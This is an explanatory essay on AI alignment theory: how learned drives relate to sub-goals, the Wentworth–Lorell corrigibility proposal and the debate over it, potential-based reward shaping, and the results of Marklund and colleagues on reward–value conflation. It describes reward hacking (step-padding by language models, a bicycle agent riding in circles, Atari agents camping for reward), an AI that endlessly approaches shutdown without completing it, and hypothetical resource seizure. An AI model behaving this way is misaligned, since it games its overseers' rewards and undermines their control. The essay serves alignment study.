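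| What the robot concludes the drives were for | What it does when the hot tap runs at 45°C |
|---|---|
| The two amounts themselves | Pours 2 litres hot and 4 cold |
| Water at 30°C | Pours equal parts, in any quantity |
| Six litres of water | Pours any mixture that adds up to 6 litres |
| Six litres of water at 30°C | Pours 3 litres of each |

The robot cannot choose between these by running more simulations of its drives. If it imagines the faulty boiler, the drives still push it towards 2 litres and 4 litres, because they respond only to the amounts. It needs other evidence, such as what the bakers do with the water. That evidence might show that the purpose is dough that rises properly, in which case 30°C is only a method, and the water should be cooler on a hot day.

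Ruthenis accepts that several merged goals may fit the same drives. This seems tolerable to Ruthenis in the case of people, since each goal would be a fair account of what they want. It may not be tolerable for an AI, because some goals might lead it to wipe out humanity and others might not.

The order in which drives are merged can matter too. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about spiders may conclude "I like spiders". Then they move to a country with many spiders and discover that being near one makes them want to run. They might settle on liking spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear because it conflicts with a value they already hold. If the same person, with the same drives, had met real spiders from the start, they might have decided that spiders are quite interesting but too frightening to like.

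#### Drives that do not merge

Some drives have no outcome in common, such as Ruthenis's examples of a taste in fruit and an opinion on the Oxford comma. An agent with two such drives keeps both and trades them off according to their strengths.

Directly opposed goals are harder to merge, as when a desire to smoke conflicts with a desire to stay healthy. If one always overrides the other, the overridden goal has no effect. But if that goal was formed by merging other goals, the agent can separate them. Perhaps the smoker wanted a way to relax and a way to feel cool. Carrying a stylish fidget toy might satisfy both without damaging the smoker's health. A smoker who accepts this substitute was treating cigarettes as a means, and would pass the devaluation test that psychologists use on rats.

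The trade-offs depend on how the planner interprets a drive's strength. Ruthenis suggests that it could try to keep the total activation of all the drives low. Turner finds this a bizarre goal and doubts that a planner would adopt it for its own sake. One reason for doubt is that an agent could reduce the activation without achieving anything. The delivery robot could cover its battery gauge, which would deactivate its drive to recharge while the battery ran flat. The robot would count this as a failure only if it cared about the battery and not just about the drive.

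### Keeping the skill without the pull

The third step also assumes that an agent can separate the skill a drive provides from the drive's influence on decisions. Ruthenis tests this with the habit of folding a blanket. An agent that studies its own drives will find this habit among them. The habit looks like a skill to use when a blanket needs folding, and it seems odd to conclude that the agent values folded blankets.

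But Ruthenis then imagines an agent with many heuristics for winning at chess, which might reasonably infer from the same kind of evidence that it values winning at chess. Unsure how to draw the line, Ruthenis counts every heuristic as both a skill and a rudimentary value, though the blanket-folding heuristic is so weak and unsophisticated that it will have almost no effect on the final result.

That answer is consistent but awkward for the argument, because if every skill is also a small value, an agent can never use a drive purely as a skill. For example, it would still have a very slight reason to fold blankets in a world without beds.

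Skills and drives are better distinguished by what triggers them. A skill is used only when the planner selects it, whereas a drive becomes active when its cue appears. For example, someone who folds blankets well, but only when tidying up, has a skill, while someone who cannot pass a crumpled blanket in a hotel corridor without folding it also has a drive. On this view, the third step requires the agent to disconnect the cue from the behavior while keeping the ability.

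At least one network has parts that would make this possible, since Mini and colleagues could redirect their maze-solving network and leave its navigation largely intact. But they made the change from outside, and the network could not have made it itself.

Whether the agent keeps learning also affects what it means to drop a drive. Ruthenis suggests that in people, a merged goal gradually becomes a drive itself. It receives the reinforcement that would once have gone to the original drives, which may fade. In a network whose weights no longer change, the original drives stay unchanged, and the merged goal is only a conclusion the agent has reached. Ruthenis sees an advantage in this, since an agent that has merged its drives wrongly can go back to them and start again. The disadvantage is that the agent must overrule the old drives every time their cues appear.

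### A sub-goal of what?

An agent needs a way to judge when a drive fails if it is to drop the drive in those situations. The warehouse robot with a drive can judge this because its planner already aims at deliveries. The argument succeeds for such an agent whenever the planner can control the drive.

Many agents may not have a goal that is independent of their drives. In Ruthenis's model, the drives supply the planner's first targets, and the planner merges these into more general goals. If such an agent asks whether a drive is a useful sub-goal, it judges the drive by goals that were built from that drive and others like it.

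An agent could use forty drives to work out a goal and then use that goal to overrule a forty-first. This is less circular than it sounds. A scientist does something similar when fitting a curve to a set of measurements and then rejecting one that lies too far from it. The measurements together determine the curve, but any one of them can be rejected. The agent could not treat all its drives as mere means at once, because they would then have no end to serve. The fourth step of the argument therefore holds for any single drive, but not for the whole set.

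Turner's comments point to a related problem, which is that some drive may always be in control. Turner does not see why drives should lose control to the planner, and thinks that more general drives might direct the examination of the others. An agent that demotes its attraction to keys would then do so because of a broader attraction, perhaps to finishing levels.

Ruthenis instead argues that the planner treats its drives as clues to what it was made for and adopts that purpose as its goal. Someone might object that an agent has no more reason to care what it was made for than people have to maximise their number of descendants. Ruthenis replies that training would build this concern in, since an agent that guesses its purpose and pursues it would earn more reward. This is another argument about what training would favour, the kind that Turner distrusts. Ruthenis also expects the agent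 to guess wrong, because its drives are only a rough guide to what training rewarded.

The argument requires only that the agent, when it decides, has some end that gives it a reason to prefer one use of the drive to another. Whether repeated merging produces a single goal is a separate question.

### What a sub-goal takes care of

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that converting a drive into a sub-goal would do much more than remove the useless detours, because an agent pursues sub-goals more considerately than terminal goals.

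The first example is a person whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person would not mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. The kitchen has milk, eggs and flour but no cocoa powder, so getting cocoa becomes a sub-goal. At this stage a melted oven or broken eggs would be a disaster, because the cake still needs both. The sub-goal therefore comes with unstated constraints against spoiling the other things the cake requires.

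An example with invented numbers shows where the constraints come from. If the baker rushes to the shop, there is a 99% chance of getting cocoa but only a 60% chance that the eggs on the edge of the table stay whole. If the baker goes carefully, the chances are 90% for cocoa and 95% for whole eggs. Assuming the two chances are independent and nothing else can go wrong, the probability of having both cocoa and whole eggs is 59.4% when rushing and 85.5% when going carefully.

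| | Cocoa | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.59 |
| Go carefully | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86 |

Someone baking a cake might rush to get cocoa if they wanted it for its own sake. If they want it only for the cake, they will be careful, and they need no special rule about protecting the eggs because the cake needs eggs too. Designers can easily lose this protection by treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which even slightly confusing the two leads to severe misalignment.

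Wentworth and Lorell then consider a restaurant, where the only terminal goal is the long-term success of the business and baking a cake is one sub-goal among many. The chef does not know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense to avoid wasting any ingredient or damaging any tool that might be useful. Other chefs are working too, so a chef who takes some eggs should put the rest back where colleagues will look, or tell them where the eggs are. The constraints now include being predictable and sharing information.

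This resembles corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down, and Wentworth and Lorell argue that the resemblance is not a coincidence. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost any goal in a restaurant, and many alignment researchers expect an AI to seize such resources for that reason. A chef whose terminal goal is the cake might well do so, but Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a chef who treats the cake as a sub-goal has a reason to leave the plates and counter free, since the other chefs need them for the same shared purpose.

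So far the chef is considerate only towards people who share the restaurant's goal, and might willingly harm a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument to people with other goals. If a few resources are useful for nearly every goal, an agent that avoids interfering with those resources will avoid interfering with nearly everyone, whatever its own terminal goal. If the terminal goal makes so little difference to this behaviour, perhaps an agent could do without one. They propose trying to build an agent in which every goal, even the highest, has the form of a sub-goal.

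The proposal is a direction for research. The theoretical work would be to take a class of optimisation problems, split them into sub-problems and write out the constraints in full, to see whether the same constraints keep appearing. The experimental work would be to train a system to work alongside many copies of itself on shared goals.

### Harms's objections

The alignment researcher Max Harms partly agrees. He accepts that when a sub-process of an agent is itself something like an agent, there is pressure for it to be corrigible. A drive for money that undermines whatever the money was for has failed to be corrigible. But Harms objects that the chefs cooperate because they want the same thing. Two agents who know they share a goal will coordinate and keep each other informed, whether or not either of them is pursuing a sub-goal.

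Harms thinks it is more important to ask whether an AI vastly more powerful than a person can remain like one of that person's limbs. The restaurant story leaves out the owner, who directs the chefs towards the restaurant's ends. Harms expects an agent with no terminal goal to be fairly easy to build, and to convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots because these are useful for anything. It would have no evident reason to respect other agents, and might learn to guard its resources from "pesky monkeys in the environment".

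Wentworth replied that Harms was thinking of subordinate agents, when the proposal was about subordinate goals. Each sub-goal is a problem to solve within constraints, and the hope is that similar constraints recur across many different terminal goals. An agent that respected these constraints would build batteries and computers only where doing so did not interfere with other plans, and would leave them available for others to use.

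Harms found this helpful and restated it as a choice between two methods. The first is forward-checking, in which the agent predicts whether each step will harm its final goal. This requires a final goal to check against, and it takes a lot of computation when several sub-plans run at once. With 10 sub-plans and 5 options for each, the agent has 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations to check. The second limits every sub-plan to local and reversible changes, which are unlikely to harm the other sub-plans, whatever those are. The agent can then consider the 50 options one by one. Wentworth confirmed that this was the idea.

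Harms still doubted that the second method could work alone. Constraints tend either to fail easily or to stop the agent from doing useful work. For example, a rule that actions must be reversible would stop the agent from cracking an egg. Exceptions to the rule could allow it, but a clever planner can exploit exceptions. Harms would prefer an agent that has a rough sense of how reversible things normally are and stops to ask someone when an action seems unusual. That requires a person in charge, and Wentworth and Lorell's agent may not have one.

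Other readers looked for cases where considerate sub-goals would give the wrong answer. One proposed a restaurant that needs to close for renovation. Closing is right for the restaurant, but the head chef who orders it makes every other chef's sub-goal impossible for weeks. Another pointed out that the constraints of a kitchen do very little to protect its cockroaches, so whose goals the agent avoids disturbing still depends on whom it cares about.

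One reader suggested replacing fixed constraints with prices. A single planner with too many decisions to consider together could give every resource an internal price, including floor space and the right to make noise, and charge each sub-plan for what it uses. Renovation would then be allowed but expensive. Wentworth accepted this, saying that hard constraints had been only an illustration and that the hope was for different goals to lead to similar systems of property rights. Prices avoid the paralysis Harms worried about. But they have to reflect what the resources are worth for some purpose, which raises the question of the final goal again.

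### Can an agent have only sub-goals?

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's essay pictures goals as points joined by arrows, with each arrow pointing from a sub-goal to the goal it serves. A terminal goal is a point that no arrow leaves. If a finite set of goals has no terminal goal, the arrows must eventually form a loop, as when an agent does A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. A video game can look like this, since the player kills monsters to gain experience and gains experience to get better at killing monsters. But the reader suspects that in people such loops always serve some basic desire outside the loop, in this case perhaps a desire for achievement.

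In decision theory, a sub-goal gets its importance from the utility of the outcomes it leads to. If an agent assigns no utility to any outcome, every action has an expected utility of zero, and the agent has no reason to choose one over another. Constraints do not provide a reason, because they rule actions out without recommending any. The agent needs something to prompt it to act, such as a request from a person, and that person's goals then function as a terminal goal.

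*Axiological Stopsigns*, an online essay on how agents evaluate outcomes, suggests that an agent deciding what to do can predict consequences only up to some convenient point in the near future and judge the situation there on its merits. It can look further ahead if it has reason to. People get along well by moving from goal to goal like this, without linking any of them to a final state of the universe.

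This fits learned drives fairly well. A drive's target, such as a full battery, could be a convenient place for the agent to stop calculating. The agent would treat the target as good without tracing what it leads to, but would not have to protect that judgment from further thought. Such an agent always has something to aim at without having fixed terminal goals. How considerate it is depends on what it takes into account when it stops to judge, so it does not automatically have the constraints that Wentworth and Lorell want.

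### Do sub-goals stay in their place?

Steven Byrnes continued the debate in May 2026 with *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He wants a definition that separates giving someone good advice from manipulating them, and he places Wentworth and Lorell's proposal among those that try to limit an AI's impact. Byrnes thinks none of these proposals provides such a definition, because advice and manipulation both change what a person wants, and even a plain fact can change it a great deal. In the restaurant, a chef can talk a colleague out of making soup without moving a plate or pan, so checking the constraints would not show whether the colleague received good advice or was manipulated.

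Wentworth answered that general intelligence seems to depend on breaking problems into sub-problems, perhaps by passing them to copies of one general problem-solver. A copy working on one sub-goal could often do better by rewriting the other copies' goals to match its own. A mind whose parts did this would get nothing complicated done. Since capable minds exist, there must be some way to keep the parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth suspects that the same solution would describe a corrigible AI.

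Byrnes doubts that minds contain separate parts of this kind. Suppose someone wants to look nice this evening and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. The only method fast enough is a hot dryer, which would shrink it. The aim of looking nice stays at the back of the person's mind while they think about drying, so they don't give it up to resolve the conflict. Byrnes compares this to examining one part of a large painting while staying aware of the rest.

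Wentworth replied that the real danger is distraction. The sub-goal of drying the sweater draws more and more attention away from the original aim. People often become absorbed in a sub-goal and forget why they began. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but said people usually notice afterwards that they missed what they wanted, feel bad about it and learn to do better.

Another participant pointed out that human brains seem to pursue sub-goals one at a time, devoting most of the mind to each, which would mean there are no rival problem-solvers to keep apart. Someone else noted that a weaker form of the puzzle remains. A person who needs to buy food may set a reminder on their phone, but they don't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and more certain to go shopping, though that might also work. Even if people think about only one thing at a time, we still need to explain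 why their thinking about food stays consistent with the rest of what they want.

The essay *managed vs unmanaged agency* offers a partial explanation. In its example, an agent wants caffeine and starts a sub-process to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken, so the agent decides on tea. A sub-process that kept trying to get coffee would interfere with the new plan. The essay suggests that minds have developed ways to prevent this, such as limiting what a sub-process can consider or shutting it down. Agents can manage their sub-processes more or less closely, so there is no sharp line between means and ends, much as Ngo argued.

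After these exchanges, Wentworth and Lorell's first claim is better supported than their last. An agent that pursues something as a sub-goal, and keeps the further goal in view, has reason to protect whatever else that goal needs. It is still only a hope that this protection extends to strangers or survives without a further goal.

### Why a bare drive has no such constraints

A comment on the essay about managed agency adds that many processes in a mind serve its goals without being under anyone's control. They are useful because some earlier selection favoured useful processes. This is a fair description of a learned drive, since training made it useful but the agent may not be managing it.

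If the baker had a drive towards cocoa instead of a sub-goal of getting it, the drive would favour rushing, because 0.99 is greater than 0.90. The eggs would not matter, because the calculation would not include the cake. A simpler drive would make the baker rush without comparing the two chances.

Training can build some care into a drive. If broken eggs had often spoiled a cake the agent was rewarded for, the drive would have come to include a detour around the table. But this care covers only problems that occurred in training, and only to the extent that they reduced reward. The drive would not protect a new glass jar on the same table. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, detours reduced reward so little that training gave the agent hardly any reason to save time.

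Other drives can also supply limits. The delivery robot's drive to recharge does not make it run people over, because its drive to stop for people is stronger. The drive to recharge is itself unchanged, however, so if the robot fails to recognise someone crouching behind a trolley, the drive to stop is not triggered and the drive to recharge keeps the robot moving.

A planner can supply much broader constraints by adopting the drive's target as a step in a larger plan. Once getting cocoa is part of making a cake, the baker has a reason to be careful with the eggs, the oven and anything else the cake turns out to need. That includes the glass jar once the baker learns that it contains the sugar. These constraints depend on the planner's final goal, so a planner that cares only about making a cake will protect only the things that affect whether it succeeds.

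The argument for treating drives as sub-goals also depends on the planner being in control when the drive becomes active. A warehouse robot may know that its trips to the charger block an aisle other robots need. If a low battery reading sends it to the charger before its planner has compared the alternatives, it will block the aisle anyway.

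## What goes wrong when a means is rewarded as an end

A planner can value a step highly without wanting it for its own sake. In the maze, for example, the key is worth nothing to the planner once the chest is open. But if training also rewards the agent for the key, the agent may learn to want to hold keys whether or not there are chests to open.

Engineers often have good reason to reward intermediate steps. An agent that gets no reward until it opens a chest may wander for a very long time before it learns to open chests. Adding bonuses for progress, which engineers call reward shaping, can speed up learning. Whether it also changes what the agent should do depends on the form of the bonus.

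### Bonuses that cancel out

One form is safe in any environment, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which may be any rough guess at how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains the potential of the state it enters, slightly discounted, and gives back the potential of the state it leaves. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

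[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. In an endless run, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a run that ends, the designer must set the final state's potential to zero, or the agent might prefer one ending to another because of the bonus. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀) for every route from the same starting point, so the bonuses cannot make one policy better than another.

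Suppose the maze agent has a potential of 2 whenever it holds a key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9 as before.

| Step | Bonus | Bonus after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Walk to the chest | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.18 |
| Open the chest, ending the run | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.62 |

The agent gets a bonus as soon as it picks up the key, but the bonuses for the whole run add up to zero. Dropping the key on the next step brings a penalty of 2, or 1.8 after discounting, which cancels the bonus for picking it up.

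A flat bonus of 2 for every pickup does not cancel. If the agent can drop the key and pick it up again, doing so forever earns 2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + …, which comes to about 10.5. Picking up the key once and then opening the chest earns 2 + 8.1 = 10.1, so the best policy under these rewards never opens the chest.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives a proof that shows why the agent's choices do not change. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, the bonuses change it to

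Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so the ranking of actions in each state does not change. The same subtraction applies to every policy's value, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other bonus for moving between states, except one that only rescales the rewards, can make a bad policy look best.

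In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives these bonuses with one that receives none but uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and under many common rules for choosing actions they behave identically. A potential for holding the key therefore works as an initial guess that keys are useful, which experience can correct. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the equivalence may not hold exactly for neural networks, since the proof concerns learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action.

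### Bonuses that accumulate

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known failure. The agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

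Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward. Moving forward and then back earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent can repeat the two moves for an unlimited total. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 at each position, moving back also loses 3. The two moves then total −2, the same as without any bonus.

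Language models can exploit similar bonuses when they are rewarded for reasoning steps as well as for the final answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. To discourage this, the researchers deducted 0.3 from the reward for any response that repeated itself without reaching the right answer.

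*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a related trick. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, models divided simple operations into many small ones. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one scores 75% on this measure. Splitting the three correct steps into nineteen raises the score to 95% without fixing the mistake. Under a formula that instead divided the reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step.

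Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, applied potentials to this problem. Their reward model estimates the probability S that the reasoning has not yet gone wrong, and uses log S as the potential. Without discounting, the reward for step t is

log(1 − h(t))

where h(t) is the estimated probability that step t goes wrong if all earlier steps were right. This reward is never positive, so padding a solution with harmless steps gains nothing. The rewards for a whole solution add up to the logarithm of its estimated chance of being correct. With some other reward models, Zhang and colleagues saw rewards keep rising while accuracy fell, and their own method held up better. It does not carry the full guarantee, however. The training had no separate reward for a correct answer, so a wrong solution that fools the reward model still scores well.

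### A small confusion with a large effect

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state environment to show that even small bonuses can make an agent circle to collect them. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an instrumental goal, with a reward of −1 per step, and then a terminal goal, with a reward of M.

The agent has two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, "move" succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. At the instrumental goal, "move" always leads to the terminal goal, while "stay" keeps the agent in place. From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state. It should maximise its average reward per step over an endless run.

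Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, so a full cycle averages 102 steps. The agent earns −1 + 20 = 19 per cycle, or 19/102 ≈ 0.19 per step, which is the most any policy can earn.

Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1. The cycle then appears to earn 21/102 ≈ 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 1. An agent that maximises this mistaken reward goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result in this environment. Even a mistaken reward of 0.2, a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal, would have the same effect.

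#### Mixing reward and value

A designer could make this mistake by confusing a state's reward with its value. Because the run never ends, Marklund and colleagues measure a state's value as the reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards, minus what it would collect over the same time at the best average rate. Only differences in value between states matter, so the table sets the value of the common state to zero.

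| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 |

The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states but nearly the highest value, because the terminal goal is one step away. A mistaken reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and up to 1. Here r is the true reward and V is the value under the best policy. The constants c > 0 and k only rescale and shift the mistaken reward, which does not affect the choice of policy. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 0 there would be no confusion, and at 1 the designer has used value in place of reward.

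With c = 1 and k = 0, the mistaken rewards in the example are as follows.

| β | Reward assigned to the instrumental goal | Apparent average for the full cycle | Apparent average for staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 18.6 | 0.38 | 18.6 |

The best policy switches when β is about 0.06. Below that, the confusion does no harm, and above it the agent gets the worst possible average. The mistaken reward of 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.10.

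By Theorem 1 in the paper, no fixed degree of conflation β is small enough to be safe. For any β above zero, every policy that maximises the mistaken reward earns a true average reward of −1 if the terminal reward M is large enough and the chance ε of leaving the common state is small enough. In the proof, the sufficient conditions are M > 9/β² and ε < β/3. With 1% conflation, this means a terminal reward above 90,000 and a chance of leaving the common state below 1 in 300. These conditions are far from necessary, since 10% conflation already causes the failure at M = 20.

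#### The same numbers as potentials

The values that cause this failure when used as rewards would be harmless if they were used as potentials. Staying at the instrumental goal would then earn no bonus, because the agent's potential would not change. Moving from the common state to the instrumental goal would add 18.6, moving on to the terminal goal would add about 1.2, and returning to the common state would subtract 19.8, so a full cycle would add nothing.

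Values used this way make very good bonuses because the agent can compare its actions by their immediate scores, without waiting for the terminal goal. At the instrumental goal, staying scores −1, while moving on scores about 0.19 (−1 plus a bonus of about 1.19). Every other step of the best cycle also scores 0.19 on average. Klassen makes a similar point for discounted rewards, where the true value function would be the ideal potential.

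The numbers in the bonus form must still be reasonably accurate when a system learns the whole combined score from data. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues on the advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best action. A reward equal to the exact advantage preserves the best policies, but in the experiments agents did poorly with rewards that only approximated it.

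### Where the confusion becomes dangerous

Two properties of the environment make it so sensitive: the agent cannot visit the high-reward state often, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value but a reward well below average. If either property were absent, the agent would not get trapped. With a reward of 1 at the instrumental goal, the agent would go round the cycle if it waited fewer than 19 steps on average in the common state, because it could then collect the reward of 20 often enough. If it could not stay at the instrumental goal, it would have to move on regardless of the reward there.

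Many environments lack the second property. In the keys-and-chests game, for example, collecting a key removes it from the maze, so an agent that wanted keys for their own sake would waste time on detours but eventually run out of keys to collect.

Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played Atari games for rewards that a model had learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must use a ladder on its way to a key that completes the level. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the model rewarded it for being close to success and it could keep collecting that reward. In *Private Eye*, an agent kept moving left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding and did not catch the suspect. It occasionally jumped towards the window but missed, which suggests that the model also rewarded near misses. Rewarding near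 misses is a different error from confusing reward and value.

The paper's hypothetical example of an AI therapist has higher stakes. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. A reward learned from therapists' choices could be given for each short period of resistance. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the reward stops at the cure. An AI therapist that maximised this reward might prompt one short success after another and never move on to longer ones.

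Marklund and colleagues also apply the idea to shutdown. The familiar concern is that an AI will resist being turned off because staying on helps it achieve almost any other goal. In their example, people want the AI to shut down, and its reward includes some credit for steps toward shutdown. Shutting down would end that credit, so the AI may earn the most reward by continually approaching shutdown without completing it.

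### How human choices cause the confusion

Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, because writing one by hand is difficult. The usual method shows people two clips of behaviour and asks which they prefer. It then fits a reward function by assuming that

P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. But people often choose something for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice alone does not distinguish the two.

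The paper therefore models a person who adds up the rewards in each clip and then adds the value of the clip's final state. Suppose both clips last one step and begin in the same state. The reward of the starting state is the same in both, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two final states. The fitting method attributes the difference between those values to reward.

In the three-state example, a person compares a clip in which the agent reaches the instrumental goal with one in which it stays in the common state. The values differ by 18.6, so the person almost always chooses the clip that reaches the instrumental goal. They also prefer moving from there to the terminal goal over staying at the instrumental goal, but only about 77% of the time, because those values differ by just 1.2. Given enough of these comparisons, the method assigns the instrumental goal a reward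 18.6 higher than that of the common state, when its true reward is 1 lower.

Theorem 2 generalises this calculation. With unlimited data and enough one-step comparisons to link all the states, directly or indirectly, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1. A further theorem shows that maximising this reward in the three-state environment again earns −1. For ε = 1/100, this result requires only a terminal reward above about 1.01.

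Longer clips contain more of the rewards themselves, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value. This is safer only if value makes up a small enough share of the mixture, with a limit of about 6% in the example. How closely people follow the assumed model is an empirical question, but some evidence supports its general direction. Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people giving feedback often signal how good an action is compared with the best available one, rather than how much immediate reward it brings.

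### From reward functions to drives

These results concern reward functions and the policies that maximise them. A learned drive is neither, since it depends on its cue. Training may also never find the reward-maximising policy, for instance if the agent never happens to stay at the instrumental goal.

The theorems are also narrow in scope. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also doubt that real learned rewards will be exact mixtures of reward and value, although they expect anticipated rewards to influence learned rewards heavily.

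The results apply more directly to a planner that adopts a drive's target as an end in itself. The warehouse robot's drive loses its cue once the battery is full, so the robot misses only two deliveries when it makes a useless trip to the charger. Suppose the planner instead adopts being at the charger as an end, and values each minute there at 1 whether or not the cue is present. If it values a delivery at 5 and can make one every ten minutes, delivering packages is worth only 0.5 per minute, so the robot stays at the charger permanently.

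Giving more weight to future rewards can make this worse. In the three-state environment, suppose the agent is at the instrumental goal, with its mistaken reward of 1, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Staying forever is worth 10. Moving on is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so the agent takes the terminal reward, as its designer wanted. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 100 and repeatedly going round the cycle only about 41, so the agent stays at the instrumental goal and never takes the terminal reward.

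The planner's behavior depends largely on how it represents the target. If it gets credit for being at the charger, it parks there. If it gets credit for each arrival, it may leave and return repeatedly, like the bicycle. If it treats the charger as a potential, it gains credit on arriving and loses it on leaving, so a trip is worthwhile only if it helps with deliveries.

A planner that wants the charger for its own sake also has no reason to keep the bay free for other robots, because the unstated constraints that Wentworth and Lorell describe come from the goal that charging serves. A fall in deliveries will not correct the planner either, because its wish to be at the charger does not depend on any prediction about deliveries.

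## Whether drives survive an agent's reflection on itself

A robot that parks at its charger permanently has adopted one drive's target as an end without weighing it against anything else. Reflection, in which an agent examines and revises its own goals, drives and ways of thinking, might correct this mistake, but it might also change the agent much more. Some researchers expect a capable agent that reflects to merge all its drives into one stable goal, which it then pursues in every situation. Others expect that what the agent wants will keep depending on the situation, however capable it becomes.

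### A fixed goal in charge

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist set out the first view to question it. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022) describes an advanced AI with a single terminal goal that nothing inside the AI can change. The AI's skills, such as playing chess or devising proofs, have their own sub-goals. An outermost process decides when to use each skill, based on what would serve the terminal goal. Nostalgebraist calls this process a wrapper and an agent with this structure a wrapper-mind.

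Humans are the obvious counterexample. They plan in many areas of life, but their goals change over time and they often welcome the change. nostalgebraist concludes that human abilities are general tools that can serve many different sub-goals without a fixed goal to direct them. A reader's reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* extends this to learning systems in general, arguing that they have various goals that depend on the situation and shift as the systems encounter new situations.

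A second essay, nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), compares values with beliefs. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty, because values grow with understanding. A wrapper-mind would have the thirty-year-old's abilities but use them to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

Turner agrees with nostalgebraist that human values are not fixed goals but gives a different reason. Suppose a parent claims to love a child unconditionally, then hears of a machine that could turn the child's mind into Napoleon's, and realises that the love would not survive this. On nostalgebraist's view, the discovery has changed the parent's value. Turner thinks the value was always limited to certain contexts, and the parent now describes it more accurately. If Turner is right, an agent can learn a great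 deal about its drives by reflecting on them without changing them.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment, replied that an AI that is not a wrapper-mind might still build one or become one, because a single fixed goal is the most efficient way to direct a very large project. Humans are weak evidence against this, since they cannot rewrite their own minds. But efficiency matters only to an agent that already knows what it wants to achieve. Turner also objected that nobody had observed a network with a single goal active in every context.

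### How varied training might produce one goal

Ruthenis argues that training pushes agents toward becoming wrapper-minds, though they may not get all the way there. The argument begins with a training process that rewards some outcome, R, in many very different environments, including some new to the agent. Any fixed collection of drives leads to R only in certain contexts, so sooner or later the drives fail, the agent earns little reward, and training changes it. The only agent that needs no more correction is one that works out how to achieve R wherever it is.

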